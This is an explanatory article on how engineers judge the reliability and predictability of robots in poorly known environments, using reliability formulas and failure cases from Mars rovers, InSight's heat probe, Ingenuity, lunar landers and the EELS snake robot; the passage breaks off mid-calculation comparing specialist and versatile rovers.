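# Reliability and Predictability of Robots in Environments That Cannot Be Fully Anticipated

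## What do reliability and predictability mean for a robot in an unfamiliar environment?

A robot's reliability is the probability that it does its required job for a stated time under stated conditions. Predictability, a separate property, is how well people can forecast what the robot will do, including when and how it will fail. Engineers can estimate both fairly well for a welding arm in a car factory, where the parts and the floor stay the same every day. When a robot will work on another planet, under an ice sheet or inside a collapsed building, they have to judge both before anyone has seen the site.

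*Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy*, a survey by Kunze, Hawes and colleagues (2018), leaves out factory robots because they can run for years mostly due to the fully known environments their owners built around them.

### How a robot works, and what distance changes

A robot works in a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings and the robot's own body. A computer uses the measurements to estimate where the robot is and what is around it, then picks an action. Motors carry out the action, and the sensors measure the result.

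Uncertainty enters this loop at several points. *Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of an Australian robotics roadmap, lists actions that do not always have the same effect, sensors that give a partial and faulty picture, and missing information about the environment and how it changes. A rover can face all of these problems on one slope: its wheels turn but do not carry it the expected distance, its cameras cannot see behind a boulder, and it has no data on the depth of the sand.

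Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot or vehicle. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes, for example, a traffic-signal network that adjusts itself, but its contrast with digital AI applies directly to robots. A system can explain correctly how to pick up a glass and still be unable to estimate the glass's mass, notice that it is slipping or adjust the grip. Mistakes are also harder to undo in the physical world. Researchers can restart a simulated run from a saved state, whereas physical systems "generally lack an exact, inexpensive reset mechanism".

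The AI in the loop is often a learned controller, meaning control software whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. It can respond to situations for which no engineer wrote a rule, but this also means that engineers cannot find out what it will do by looking up a rule.

The distance to Mars prevents a person from stepping in quickly when a rover gets into trouble. Vandi Verma of NASA says a signal takes 4 to 22 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions. If a rover driving at 100 metres per hour photographs a ledge ahead, the picture must reach Earth and a stop command must travel back. The rover covers between 13 and 73 metres before the command arrives, even if the operator reacts instantly. Operators therefore do not steer in real time. *Mars in a Minute* (2012) explains that engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the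 NASA centre that runs the Mars rovers, send commands overnight for the next day's drive. They can also send new software, but they cannot send someone to repair a broken wheel.

### Reliability, and the clause that fails

NASA's reliability standard for spaceflight systems (2017) defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its intended function "for a specified interval under stated conditions". According to Adams in *Reliability*, a short guide from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, a statement of reliability is incomplete unless it includes a probability, a function, a time and a set of conditions.

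The simplest formula starts from one assumption: a working robot has the same small chance of failing in every hour, whatever its age. Call that failure rate λ. In a large imaginary fleet, the number of working robots then shrinks by the same fraction each hour, which is exponential decay. The average time to failure is 1/λ. Engineers usually call this average the MTBF, the mean time between failures, and write

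R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF)

where R(t) is the probability of getting through t hours without a failure. With an MTBF of 1,000 hours and a task of 100 hours, R = exp(−0.1) = 0.905, or about 90%.

A robot with an MTBF of 1,000 hours has a reliability of exp(−1), about 37%, for a 1,000-hour task, and half of a fleet of such robots will have failed after 693 hours. It is therefore a mistake to read the MTBF as a period of trouble-free work. These figures also assume a constant failure rate, which may not hold. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, recommends the constant-rate model for the long middle part of a product's life, after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in.

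Adams compares two products that both last 100 hours on average to show how much the shape of the failure curve matters. The first follows the exponential model and has a reliability of 0.905 over a 10-hour mission. The second has lifetimes that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 hours, and its reliability over the same mission is 0.988. For missions longer than about 120 hours, the first is more reliable, so a buyer cannot choose between them from average life alone.

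All of this arithmetic holds only "under stated conditions", which Adams, in another guide, specifies as environment and loads. In an unknown place, those conditions are the first assumption to fail. Suppose engineers measured the MTBF of 1,000 hours on firm, dry sand, but the landing site has fine dust that gets into the joints and makes failures five times as frequent. The original figure is still correct for firm, dry sand, but at the landing site the MTBF is 200 hours, and reliability over the 100-hour task drops from 90% to 61%.

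A wider error bar does not solve this problem because, as Adams notes, a confidence interval covers only uncertainty about the model's parameters, such as the exact value of the MTBF. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply the same requirements to AI that hardware reliability engineering applies to machines. A reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the conditions for which engineers designed and tested the system) and evidence, which counts only while the conditions stay materially the same.

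Engineers can define a robot's operating envelope in numbers when the environment is well mapped. According to Ono, Thakker and colleagues in *To Boldly Go Where No Robots Have Gone Before*, the rover Perseverance had to drive itself at 100 metres per hour on "benign" ground and 86 on complex ground. Benign ground had slopes of at most 15 degrees and rocks covering at most 7% of the surface. JPL could set and check this requirement because an orbiter had already photographed the landing site in detail. Nobody can yet write such a requirement for the inside of an ice vent on Saturn's moon Enceladus.

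### Failing often and failing without warning

Two hypothetical robots carry samples across a hillside. Robot A fails on 10% of its runs, always on wet slopes that it can see ahead. Robot B fails on 5% of its runs, with no pattern that anyone can find. Robot B is more reliable, so it would look better on a specification sheet.

In use, robot A can become more reliable than robot B. Operators can route robot A around wet slopes, which nearly eliminates its failures as long as other routes exist. They can't reduce robot B's failures this way, because every run carries the same 5% risk. Its chance of completing 20 runs without a failure is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

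Robot B is the better choice if the sample lies on a wet slope. Robot A's advantage also depends on a pattern that people learned somewhere else. On a new world, a slope of loose frost might look dry to the cameras but behave like a wet one. A would then fail more often than B and give no more warning than B does.

AI researchers have drawn the same distinction. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because a failure can be predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the point with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is, so a passenger could check the route or the weather and decide whether to go. For two more, the passenger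 would need to check both. No simple rule fits the last two, so the passenger would know little more than the average.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turned the distinction into measurements. They tested 15 language models as software agents on general assistant tasks (GAIA) and simulated customer service tasks (τ-bench), running every task five times. Their vocabulary differs from the engineering one because they use "reliability" as an umbrella term for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Pan and colleagues also list predictability as a separate dimension. The terminology is not settled, but both groups treat predictability as something that a success rate does not capture.

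To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was and compared the answers with the results. Two of their measures, calibration and discrimination, show how the robots on the hillside differ. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate, so with perfect calibration, tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the tasks that succeed from those that fail, with higher confidence on the successes. If robot B reports 95% confidence before every run, its calibration is perfect, but it has no discrimination because it is equally confident before the runs that fail. If robot A reports 0% confidence on wet slopes and 100% elsewhere, its calibration and discrimination are both perfect.

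A third measure, the Brier score, combines the two. In the version that Rabanser and colleagues use, it is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Robot A scores 1.00 and Robot B scores 0.95, although B fails half as often. Because the scores are close, a reader who saw only them could miss that B's confidence is useless for choosing routes.

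In the experiments, calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on a repeat run. Across 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose only a little, while accuracy rose much more.

How far this carries over to robots is uncertain. The agents worked with web pages and databases, so the tests did not include physical failures such as slipping or breaking. The researchers also asked for confidence after each task was finished, whereas a rover's operators need a warning before it reaches a slope. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to meeting that need because it includes forecasts that a separate model or a person can make before the system runs.

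### Variation, ignorance and the unknown unknown

A robot can cope with varied conditions through robustness or adaptability. Robustness means performing acceptably as conditions vary, without changing behaviour or design. Adaptability means changing behaviour or function after deployment in response to what the robot or its operators find. Kunze and colleagues observe that long-term operation in a completely known and unchanging environment depends only on robustness.

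Perseverance's navigation software is a good example of robustness. It draws a box around each wheel and checks that the wheel would be safe anywhere inside the box, so a slip within that margin does no harm. Larger boxes reduce the risk of a critical failure but can make the rover overly cautious. Ono, Thakker and colleagues report that the engineers sized the boxes to cover every slip the older rover Curiosity had recorded in normal driving from 2012 until about 2018. A more adaptable rover might measure its own slip each day and resize the boxes. It could then handle ground unlike any Curiosity drove on, but its operators would have to predict behaviour that keeps changing.

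Slip data also show the difference between random variation and lack of knowledge. Even on soil that engineers have studied for years, wheel slip varies from one metre to the next. More data improve the estimate of this variation but do not reduce it. By contrast, a particular rock has a definite strength, and a good measurement would remove the uncertainty about it.

The remedies also differ. If a drill jams at random on one attempt in ten, two independent attempts will both fail only once in a hundred. But if it fails because the rock is too soft, a second attempt on the same rock will probably fail too, so multiplying the two probabilities would greatly underestimate the chance that both attempts fail.

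Lack of knowledge comes in degrees. A known unknown is a quantity or event that designers know they are uncertain about. They can put it into the calculation. Say the engineers in the dust example suspect the dust in advance and give it one chance in five. Reliability over 100 hours is then 0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.607, or about 85%. An unknown unknown is a condition or failure that designers did not think of and so did not model. It has no term in that sum, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. (Whether engineers can do better than zero is a problem with methods of its own.)

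The same event can be an unknown unknown for one person and a known unknown for another. For example, a wheel designer who has tested only on uniform sand may never think of a thin, hard crust over loose powder, which holds for a moment and then gives way. A geologist who has worked on salt flats would raise the possibility, and would be unsure only of how thick the crust is and where it lies. Whether something is an unknown unknown therefore depends as much on the team's knowledge as on the planet, and a team can eliminate some unknown unknowns by adding someone with the right experience to the review. JPL had a team of specialists choose the rocks for testing Perseverance's drill. Even so, the first rock that the rover cored on Mars crumbled to powder, unlike any of the six types in the tests.

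### Why the ground surprises more than the orbit

Most physical surprises in planetary exploration happen when a machine touches something. A spacecraft coasting far from any atmosphere, by contrast, moves almost entirely under gravity. Its acceleration towards a planet of mass M at distance r is GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant, and doesn't depend on the spacecraft's mass or shape. Navigators who know its position and velocity at one moment can calculate its path far ahead. Small disturbances, such as the pressure of sunlight, build up slowly, and navigators can detect them by radio tracking in time to correct the course.

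A wheel on soil has no comparably simple law. In the standard textbook model, soil gives way when the sideways stress on it exceeds c + σ tan φ, where σ is the pressure pushing down, c is the cohesion that holds the grains together, and φ is an angle that expresses the friction between them. Before a landing, engineers have at best rough estimates of c and φ, and both can change within a metre. Each wheel also alters the soil, so the wheel behind it meets different ground. Cohesion alone can decide the outcome. Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, name unexpectedly low cohesion as the likely reason why the heat probe of the Mars lander InSight never reached its planned depth. When a robot drills into rock, the rock's interior is also unmeasured.

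Images from orbit are of limited help in predicting the terrain a robot will meet. Ono, Thakker and colleagues write that the best images of Perseverance's landing site had a resolution of 25 centimetres, and that engineers used them to make a slope map at 1 metre and a rock-density map at 30 metres. A 20-centimetre rock is smaller than one pixel of the original image. A sharper camera would show more rocks, but it would not measure how strong they are or what lies beneath them. Orbiters can provide only coarse radar maps of caves and the interiors of icy moons.

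Space agencies have usually handled this by sending low-risk flybys and orbiters first and saving contact with the ground for later missions. Ono, Selva and colleagues count 22 missions in NASA's Mars campaign. That sequence depends on short trips. Mars is six to eight months away, but Saturn's moons are about ten years away, so a robot that lands there may have to drive and drill on ground no earlier machine has touched.

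## How have robots failed when conditions were not as expected?

Both of the rovers that NASA landed on Mars in January 2004 got stuck in weak soil, and no orbiter can measure soil strength. Opportunity got free after 39 Martian days, but Spirit never got out.

### Two rovers in soft sand

By April 2005 the Mars rover Opportunity had crossed dozens of similar-looking sand ripples without incident (Science News, *Opportunity rolls out of Purgatory*). Its drivers assumed that the next ripples would be just as firm and sent it on a "blind drive", with no checks for obstacles or on its forward progress. Steve Squyres, the mission's lead scientist, said in David's *A Mars Rover's Great Escape* (2005) that blind driving covers ground quickly and that the team used it only on terrain it thought very benign.

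On 26 April, the rover Opportunity was nearly 40 metres into a planned 90-metre drive when its wheels began to slip on a ripple about a third of a metre tall. The wheels kept turning long enough to have covered the remaining distance. According to JPL's *Opportunity's Sol 446 Position, with Relative Heights*, the rover stopped only when it sensed that it had not properly completed a turn at the end of the drive.

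Engineers measure this problem as slip, the share of the wheels' turning that does not become motion:

slip = 1 − (distance moved ÷ distance the wheels turned)

The team spent more than a week testing escape methods on Earth, then had Opportunity turn its wheels slowly from 13 May to 4 June. JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Rolls Free on Mars* reports enough wheel rotation to have driven 192 metres without slipping. The rover needed to move about one metre to get out, so slip averaged roughly 99.5%.

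Dozens of safe crossings were good evidence that most ripples were firm, but weak evidence that all were. If each ripple had a 3% chance of trapping the rover, the rover would still cross 36 in a row about one time in three.

Opportunity's software already included safety checks, and the team turned many of them back on. A driver told SpaceRef that the rover then stopped about every 5 metres to check its slip. It compared pictures of nearby features to work out how far it had really moved. On 26 April this check would have limited the useless spinning to about 5 metres instead of about 50. In October 2005 it halted a 45-metre drive after the first 5-metre segment because slip had reached 44.5%, above the 40% limit. The checks slowed the rover, and Squyres doubted that it would soon repeat its drives of more than 200 metres.

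In 2009 the Mars rover Spirit got stuck when its wheels broke through a crust into soft sand. Lakdawalla (2009) reported in *Highlights from today's Spirit press briefing* that the sand appeared to fill a small crater that was invisible to the eye. The team found the crater by making a height map from Spirit's own pictures and subtracting the general slope of the ground. Spirit had taken those pictures before it got stuck, but the team recognised the crater only afterwards.

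Spirit's left wheels were in the crater and its right wheels were on firmer ground. One of its six wheels had failed in 2006, and another stopped on 28 November 2009, during the rescue, which left four, according to JPL's *Just a Few More Approaches to Try for Extrication* (2010). Winter was also approaching, and the solar panels would soon produce too little power for driving. In January 2010 NASA declared Spirit a stationary science platform, although JPL's *NASA's Mars Rover Spirit Starts a New Chapter* also reported that the latest drives had gone better than any since the rover got stuck. The sand, the two broken wheels and the season all contributed, and it is hard to say whether Spirit would have escaped if any one of them had been absent.

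### A probe that met its requirements

The heat probe on NASA's InSight lander, nicknamed the mole, failed even though it met its main written requirements. It was 40 centimetres long and 2.7 centimetres thick. It was supposed to hammer itself 3 to 5 metres into Mars, pulling a cable of temperature sensors behind it, but it only got about as deep as its own length.

Spohn, Hudson and colleagues (2021) explain the mole's mechanism in *The InSight-HP3 Mole on Mars*. A motor compresses a spring, which drives a small hammer forwards into the casing and pushes a heavier mass backwards. A softer spring catches that mass, but the casing still receives a recoil of 5 to 6 newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram on Earth. The casing bounces back unless something holds it in place. The designers relied on loose sand to flow around the mole and grip it by friction.

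The mole's designers had reasons to expect loose sand. Earlier landers had found crusts only a few centimetres thick, and measurements of how the ground at the landing site warms and cools showed no sign of a crust. But the mole hit a crust that Spohn and colleagues estimate was about 20 centimetres thick.

A crust can deprive a probe of friction because cohesive soil stands up by itself. In standard soil theory, the sideways pressure on a buried wall at depth z is

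Kρgz − 2c√K

where ρ is the soil's density, g is gravity, c is cohesion and K is a number that depends on the friction between grains. For a friction angle of 30 degrees, K is one third. With the density that the team measured, about 1,200 kilograms per cubic metre, the first term comes to roughly 590 pascals at a depth of 40 centimetres on Mars. A cohesion of about 510 pascals is enough to cancel it. From the steep walls of the pit around the mole, researchers estimated a cohesion of 5,800 pascals. The hole therefore stayed open, and the soil barely pressed on the casing.

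The mole team's account contradicts the low-cohesion explanation that Ono and colleagues gave in *Planetary Exploration 3.0*. The team's account is better supported because it rests on nearly two years of work at the hole.

The failure took a long time to diagnose. On 1 March 2019 the team expected the mole's tip to reach 70 centimetres within a few hundred strokes, but it had not done so after 3,881. The team suspected gravel or a stone and ordered another 4,720 strokes, but saw no sign of progress. They could not read the depth directly because the sensor measured how much cable the mole had pulled out, and a slack loop in the cable kept it from registering anything until the tip was 54 centimetres down. The tip got no deeper than 37 centimetres during these attempts. The team later used the lander's robotic arm to lift away the mole's housing and push on the mole, which got it fully underground.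 A last attempt to dig without help failed in January 2021.

The hammer was reliable. Equivalent units survived more than 60,000 strokes on Earth, and the one on Mars showed no loss of performance. The weak point was the requirement that the mole reach a depth of at least 3 metres in two named test sands. The team had also tried a sharp-grained crushed basalt called Syar, which was much harder to penetrate, but kept it only as a limiting case because they had no evidence of such sand in the Mars data. A redesign for strongly cohesive, high-friction soil did not seem feasible with the time and money available. Another instrument then delayed the launch by two years, and the mole team spent the extra time mainly on making wires and connectors tougher.

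Testing in Syar would probably have exposed only part of the problem. In the more dependable laboratory test, a mix of Syar and dust had a cohesion of 60 pascals, about a hundredth of the crust's. Spohn and colleagues recommend a heavier mole with less recoil and a support that holds it until it is about two body lengths down.

### A helicopter over bare sand

NASA sent the helicopter Ingenuity to Mars to attempt up to five test flights in 30 days, but it flew 72 times in almost three years. Its navigation software worked out how fast it was moving by tracking features on the ground with a downward-looking camera. The designers assumed the ground would be flat with plenty of pebbles, but Ingenuity's last flights were over steep, nearly featureless sand ripples.

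Without visible features on the ground, a helicopter has to estimate its speed from its motion sensors, and small errors add up. For example, a constant acceleration error of 0.1 metres per second squared becomes a speed error of 1.2 metres per second after 12 seconds. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity could land safely only if its sideways speed was no more than about 0.5 metres per second.

The problem developed over three flights. The team's chief engineer, Travis Brown, told SpaceNews that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, in December 2023, though its performance stayed within the range seen on earlier flights. On Flight 71, the helicopter made an emergency landing while moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the design value. It bounced but appeared undamaged.

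Flight 72 of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to help the operators determine its location. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. At 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating. The most likely sequence, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), is that Ingenuity hit the slope of a ripple at high sideways speed and that the sudden pitch and roll overloaded the spinning blades. All four snapped about a third of the way from the tip.

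The investigators are more certain about why navigation failed than about how the blades broke. Flight data directly show the navigation system losing track of surface features. The team inferred the order of events at touchdown from limited data and photographs, and has already dropped its first theory, that the blades struck the ground. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said that fatigue or hidden damage from Flight 71 might have broken the blades just before landing. The operators knew about the hazard before the last take-off, but the helicopter was already sitting among the ripples, so any further flight had to start there.

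### Lunar landings in 2024 and 2025

Unexpected conditions are especially hard for landers because they cannot stop during a descent while someone examines a strange reading. Six robotic spacecraft tried to land on the Moon in 2024 and 2025. China's Chang'e 6 and Blue Ghost, built by the American company Firefly Aerospace, landed upright and worked. Three others reached the surface but tipped over or came to rest in the wrong position, and one crashed.

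Japan's SLIM lunar lander lost thrust from one of its two main engines about 50 metres above the surface in January 2024. It landed only about 55 metres from its target but came to rest nose-down. A month later, the laser rangefinders on Odysseus, a lunar lander from the American company Intuitive Machines, could not fire because workers had not released a safety switch before launch. Odysseus touched down too fast and tipped over.

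Intuitive Machines' second lander, Athena, ended up on its side in a crater near the lunar south pole in March 2025. The company blamed noisy altimeter readings, long shadows from the low Sun, and craters that looked different close up than in the orbital pictures the lander's navigation relied on. Resilience, from the Japanese company ispace, crashed that June. According to ispace, the laser rangefinder delivered valid heights too late for the lander to brake.

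An earlier ispace lander failed in April 2023 even though its altimeter worked. As the craft crossed a cliff at the rim of a crater, its measured height jumped by about 3 kilometres. The programmers had not allowed for this cliff and had set the software to treat a jump that large as a sensor fault, so it ignored the correct reading. The lander calculated that it had reached the surface when it was still about 5 kilometres up, and it ran out of fuel.

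### Failure data from robots on Earth

Robots on Earth provide useful evidence because people can count their breakdowns over many hours of use. *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of ground robots in search and rescue and military work. The mean time between failures was 6 to 20 hours. If the failure rate is constant, a robot in that range has between a 19% and a 61% chance of completing a 10-hour shift without a failure. The leading cause differed between studies. In one, half of the failures came from the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, and in another, 54% came from the control system. Carlson and Murphy also listed designing robots for too narrow a range of conditions as a common cause.

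Those machines are more than twenty years old, so the figures are dated. Later indoor robots ran for much longer. Kunze and colleagues give 28 and 13 days as the longest uninterrupted runs of two research systems in offices and similar buildings. The average run would be shorter.

More recent public counts for humanoid robots come from unusual settings. In April 2025, 21 humanoids started a half-marathon in Beijing, accompanied by human handlers, and six finished. The winner fell once and needed three battery changes. The race provides some evidence about endurance on a paved road, but it can't be used to estimate how often a robot would fail in a warehouse.

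In the damaged reactors at Fukushima, operators often knew the hazards in general but not their exact positions. In 2015 a shape-changing robot got stuck in a gap in a floor grating. In 2017 debris jammed a track on another robot before the robot reached the area beneath the reactor vessel. In 2024 workers lined up the pipes for pushing a retrieval device into the reactor in the wrong order, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, stopped the attempt. TEPCO later retrieved a small sample of melted fuel.

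Under ice, a failure often destroys the evidence too. The British vehicle Autosub2 disappeared beneath an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005, and the Swedish vehicle Ran disappeared beneath another in 2024. With no wreck to examine, investigators can compare possible causes but cannot easily choose between them. (Engineers have still used such losses to estimate the odds of survival on later missions.)

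### What caused the failures, and who could have known

Most of these cases had more than one cause. The table groups the cases that have a reasonably clear explanation by their main cause.

| Main cause | Cases | Other contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption about the environment | Opportunity, Spirit, InSight's mole, Ingenuity, Fukushima robots of 2015 and 2017 | Progress checks switched off (Opportunity), failed wheels (Spirit), no early depth reading (mole) |
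| Component fault | SLIM, Resilience | Little time to recover during descent |
| Software or design error | ispace's lander of 2023 | A crater rim higher than the software allowed for |
| Operator or assembly error | Odysseus, Fukushima pipes of 2024 | Little time to recover during descent (Odysseus) |

Athena belongs in two rows, because a noisy sensor and difficult lighting both played a part.

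Most of the environmental failures involved hazards that were at least partly known beforehand. Opportunity's drivers knew that sand can trap a wheel, but they judged the risk small on that terrain. The mole's designers listed the soil's mechanical properties among their major unknowns and planned for a crust, but a much thinner one than the mole encountered. Ingenuity's team had seen its navigation fail on the previous flight. The rock that crumbled and left Perseverance's first sample tube empty was an extreme case, but soft rocks are familiar.

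Spirit's accident comes closest to a true unknown unknown, but it also shows why such cases are hard to count. Soft sand was a known risk, but probably nobody had listed a hidden crater full of soft sand under a crust, with only the left wheels inside. For almost any accident, whether it counts as an unknown unknown depends on how detailed the description is. A more useful test is whether considering the broad risk would have led to a different design or plan. For Opportunity it would have, because a slip check works regardless of why the sand is soft. For the mole, the risk that the soil would be stronger than expected called for a heavier machine, and the project had limited room for that.

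Hindsight makes a hazard look more foreseeable than it was. Investigators search for the one warning that mattered, but designers had to weigh that warning among hundreds of others that were not followed by a failure.

The ranking of causes would be different for another collection of failures. NASA's *Significant Incidents In Uncrewed Missions* has 38 entries up to 2021, most of them about spacecraft in flight. The most common cause is broken parts, such as gyroscopes, batteries, fuel lines and power supplies. Several entries involve human mistakes, such as the unconverted units that led to the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter and the wrongly installed switch that prevented the Genesis capsule from opening its parachute. Only two mention conditions on the surface of another world: Surveyor 3 did not restart after a lunar night, and Opportunity stopped communicating after a dust storm. The list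 omits Spirit's entrapment and the failure of InSight's mole. It also has some wrong dates, including a 1962 failure of a satellite launched in 1980, so it is better for a rough picture than for exact statistics.

None of these collections gives a failure rate. Dramatic cases get more publicity, and calculating a rate requires the total number of attempts, including the successful ones. Surprises that end well also get less attention. For example, the asteroid Bennu was much rockier than NASA had expected, but the OSIRIS-REx team changed its navigation method and the mission went ahead.

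Success rates are available for whole missions. Ono and colleagues count 20 NASA spacecraft sent to the Moon before the Apollo landings, of which the first ten all failed and 40% succeeded overall. In the Mars programme that began in 1990, 11 of 14 spacecraft (79%) succeeded. But a mission can succeed even if one of its machines fails. InSight's other instruments kept working without the mole, and Spirit had worked for years before it got stuck.

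A robot that operates for longer also has more chances to fail. A helicopter with a 1% risk of loss on every flight has a 95% chance of surviving five flights but only a 48% chance of surviving 72. Ingenuity's crash is therefore weak evidence that the helicopter was unreliable at the job NASA built it for. Spirit similarly got stuck more than five years into a mission planned for 90 days.

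## What does a robot give up by being built for many situations?

A robot that can cope with many situations carries parts it does not need on most days. Those parts add mass, draw power and can break. Greater versatility, meaning a wider range of tasks or conditions that one robot can handle, therefore makes the robot slower, less energy-efficient or less reliable. A designer has to judge whether the extra situations are likely enough to justify these drawbacks.

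### A helicopter for one site and a snake for many

JPL engineers designed the proposed Sample Recovery Helicopter for a single place on Mars. It would weigh about 3 kilograms, fly like Ingenuity, and have four small wheels and a light arm. The helicopter would collect nine sample tubes that Perseverance left on flat ground at a site called Three Forks, in case the rover could not deliver its own set. It would land about 2 metres from a tube, drive up to it and park to within 1.5 centimetres in one direction and 4 in the other.

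Perseverance had photographed this ground so closely that the team could map rocks only a few millimetres high. As Ono and colleagues explain in *To Boldly Go Where No Robots Have Gone Before*, the team calculated that wheels able to cross 3-centimetre rocks would give more than 99% confidence of reaching the tubes, and that the machine would need to handle slopes of only up to 5.5 degrees. The wheels could therefore be tiny, which saved mass and space. The same machine might be useless in a field of 10-centimetre rocks, but it would not have to cross one to reach the tubes.

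JPL's EELS (Exobiology Extant Life Surveyor) is a snake-like robot for places that nobody has photographed closely. Its designers want it to crawl across Saturn's moon Enceladus and climb down a vent that is blowing out water vapour. They do not know how wide the vents are or how their walls are shaped.

EELS is a chain of nearly identical modules. Each module can bend, twist and turn screws on its outer surface. Neighbouring screws have opposite threads, so turning them in opposite directions drives the robot forwards, and turning them all the same way rolls it sideways. It can also lock the screws and move by changing its shape, as a sidewinder snake does.

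Engineers measure this kind of flexibility in degrees of freedom, the independent ways a mechanism can move. The EELS 1.0 prototype, which is 4.4 metres long and weighs about 83 kilograms, has 30 in ten modules. Perseverance's arm has five. An arm needs six to place a tool at any point and any angle, but none of the rover's tasks requires the sixth.

In the original EELS 1.0, gears forced the two screws on each module to turn in opposite directions, which prevented the robot from rolling sideways. The team removed one screw from every module to allow that movement, leaving half as many screws to grip the ground.

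### What EELS has done in the field

EELS 1.0 has climbed sandy slopes of about 20 degrees and a snowy slope of about 35 degrees, the latter without an operator steering. In one sand test it dug itself in while moving forwards, then switched to sidewinding and rolled out easily. Ono and colleagues compare this with the 39 Martian days that the rover Opportunity spent stuck in a sand ripple, where all it could try was turning its wheels.

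The comparison makes EELS look somewhat better than it should. EELS has software meant for choosing gaits, but in this test human operators recognised the trap and chose the new gait. The two traps were also different, so the escape does not show how EELS would have done in Opportunity's ripple, but it does show that a second gait can solve a problem caused by the first.

The hardest trials took place on Canada's Athabasca Glacier in September 2023. Paton, Rieber and colleagues (2024) recorded the trials day by day, including the failures, in *2023 EELS Field Tests at Athabasca Glacier*. More than 40 people took part. The expedition lasted 20 days including travel, with eight days spent moving people and equipment, and nine full days and two half days spent testing.

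For the vertical tests, the team used another robot, EELS 1.5, which weighs about 50 kilograms. It has two arms, each with three heated screws. The arms push against opposite walls of an ice shaft while the screws melt into the ice and turn to move the robot up or down.

EELS 1.5 held its own weight on five of the seven test days. Snow in the electrical connectors ruined the first day. In one shaft the robot climbed 2 centimetres one day and 5 centimetres the next before sliding back, partly because the shaft widened towards the top. In a shaft with straighter walls it descended about 1.5 metres on each of two consecutive days. Operators set the arm positions for the first descent. For the second, the robot adjusted its own push using force measurements, and Paton and colleagues describe that descent as fully autonomous. It was the third run that day. The robot had lost its grip on the first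 run after a generator fault left the screws unheated, and an operator's mistake had ended the second.

The descent was "fully autonomous" only in a narrow sense. People hanging on ropes had placed the robot in the shaft, and its laser scanner only recorded data, so the robot did not plan a route. It descended 1.5 metres, while on Enceladus EELS would have to descend a few hundred metres to reach liquid under one theory of how the vents work, and much further under another. Still, the robot had to support its full weight against Earth's gravity, which the team treats as a stand-in for resisting the upward push of a vent's jet.

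On the glacier's surface, EELS 1.0 crawled about 10 metres down a slope into an ice channel along a path it had planned itself. On the way out its tail kept getting stuck, and operators raised and lowered the tail by hand. The robot stopped itself in front of a pool but could not find a way round it without help.

These results support the EELS design more than they support any single robot. The two prototypes share the same kinds of joints and the same software, as Ono and colleagues stress. But Paton and colleagues call EELS 1.5 "highly specialized for vertical mobility tests", and it lacks the middle section of the snake-like body. A mission to a vent would require one robot to cross the ice and then climb down a shaft, and neither prototype did both.

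### The cost in energy

Wheels generally use less energy than legs on firm, level ground. A person on a bicycle uses about a third of the energy needed to walk the same distance. In 2019 Marko Bjelonic and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported that putting powered wheels on the feet of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, cut its cost of transport (the energy used divided by weight times distance) by 83% compared with walking.

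Slip takes away this advantage. If a wheel uses the same energy for every turn, then

energy per metre moved = energy per metre turned ÷ (1 − slip)

At 50% slip a wheeled rover uses twice as much energy per metre as it does without slip, and at 90% it uses ten times as much. A walking gait that uses three times as much energy as rolling without slip becomes more efficient than wheels above 67% slip, and one that uses six times as much does so above 83%. These figures assume that the walker's feet do not slip, and that slipping does not change the effort of turning the wheel, which is only roughly true. Saving energy is thus a weak reason to give a rover legs, because wheels use less energy until they slip very badly. Avoiding getting stuck is a better reason, since a rover that is slipping that badly may already be digging itself in.

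Tests of two rovers with extra joints are consistent with this. The Asterix rover has two more degrees of freedom in its body than it needs for driving. In tests on imitation lunar soil summarised by Ono and colleagues, ordinary driving used the least energy on slopes of up to 20 degrees, but a squirming gait that shifted the load between the wheels was more efficient on steeper slopes. Other unusual gaits reduced slip by 15 to 20%. IceSimian, which has a wheel at the end of each of its four limbs, crossed jagged salt in Death Valley and a glacier in Alaska. Rolling was more efficient on flat ground, while inching like a caterpillar was more dependable on steep slopes.

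Asterix and IceSimian can roll normally whenever the ground allows it, which saves the extra energy an awkward gait would use, but they still have to carry the motors and joints for that gait.

### How much speed is an escape worth?

Suppose that a specialist rover drives 100 metres a day, and that the first sand trap ends its mission. A versatile rover drives only 60 metres a day but escapes from every trap. Both missions last 1,000 days. If p is the chance of meeting a trap on any one day and T is the number of days, the specialist's average total distance in metres is

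100 × (1 − exp(−pT)) ÷ p

The term exp(−pt) is the chance that the rover is still free after t days. Adding up that chance over the whole mission gives the average number of driving days.

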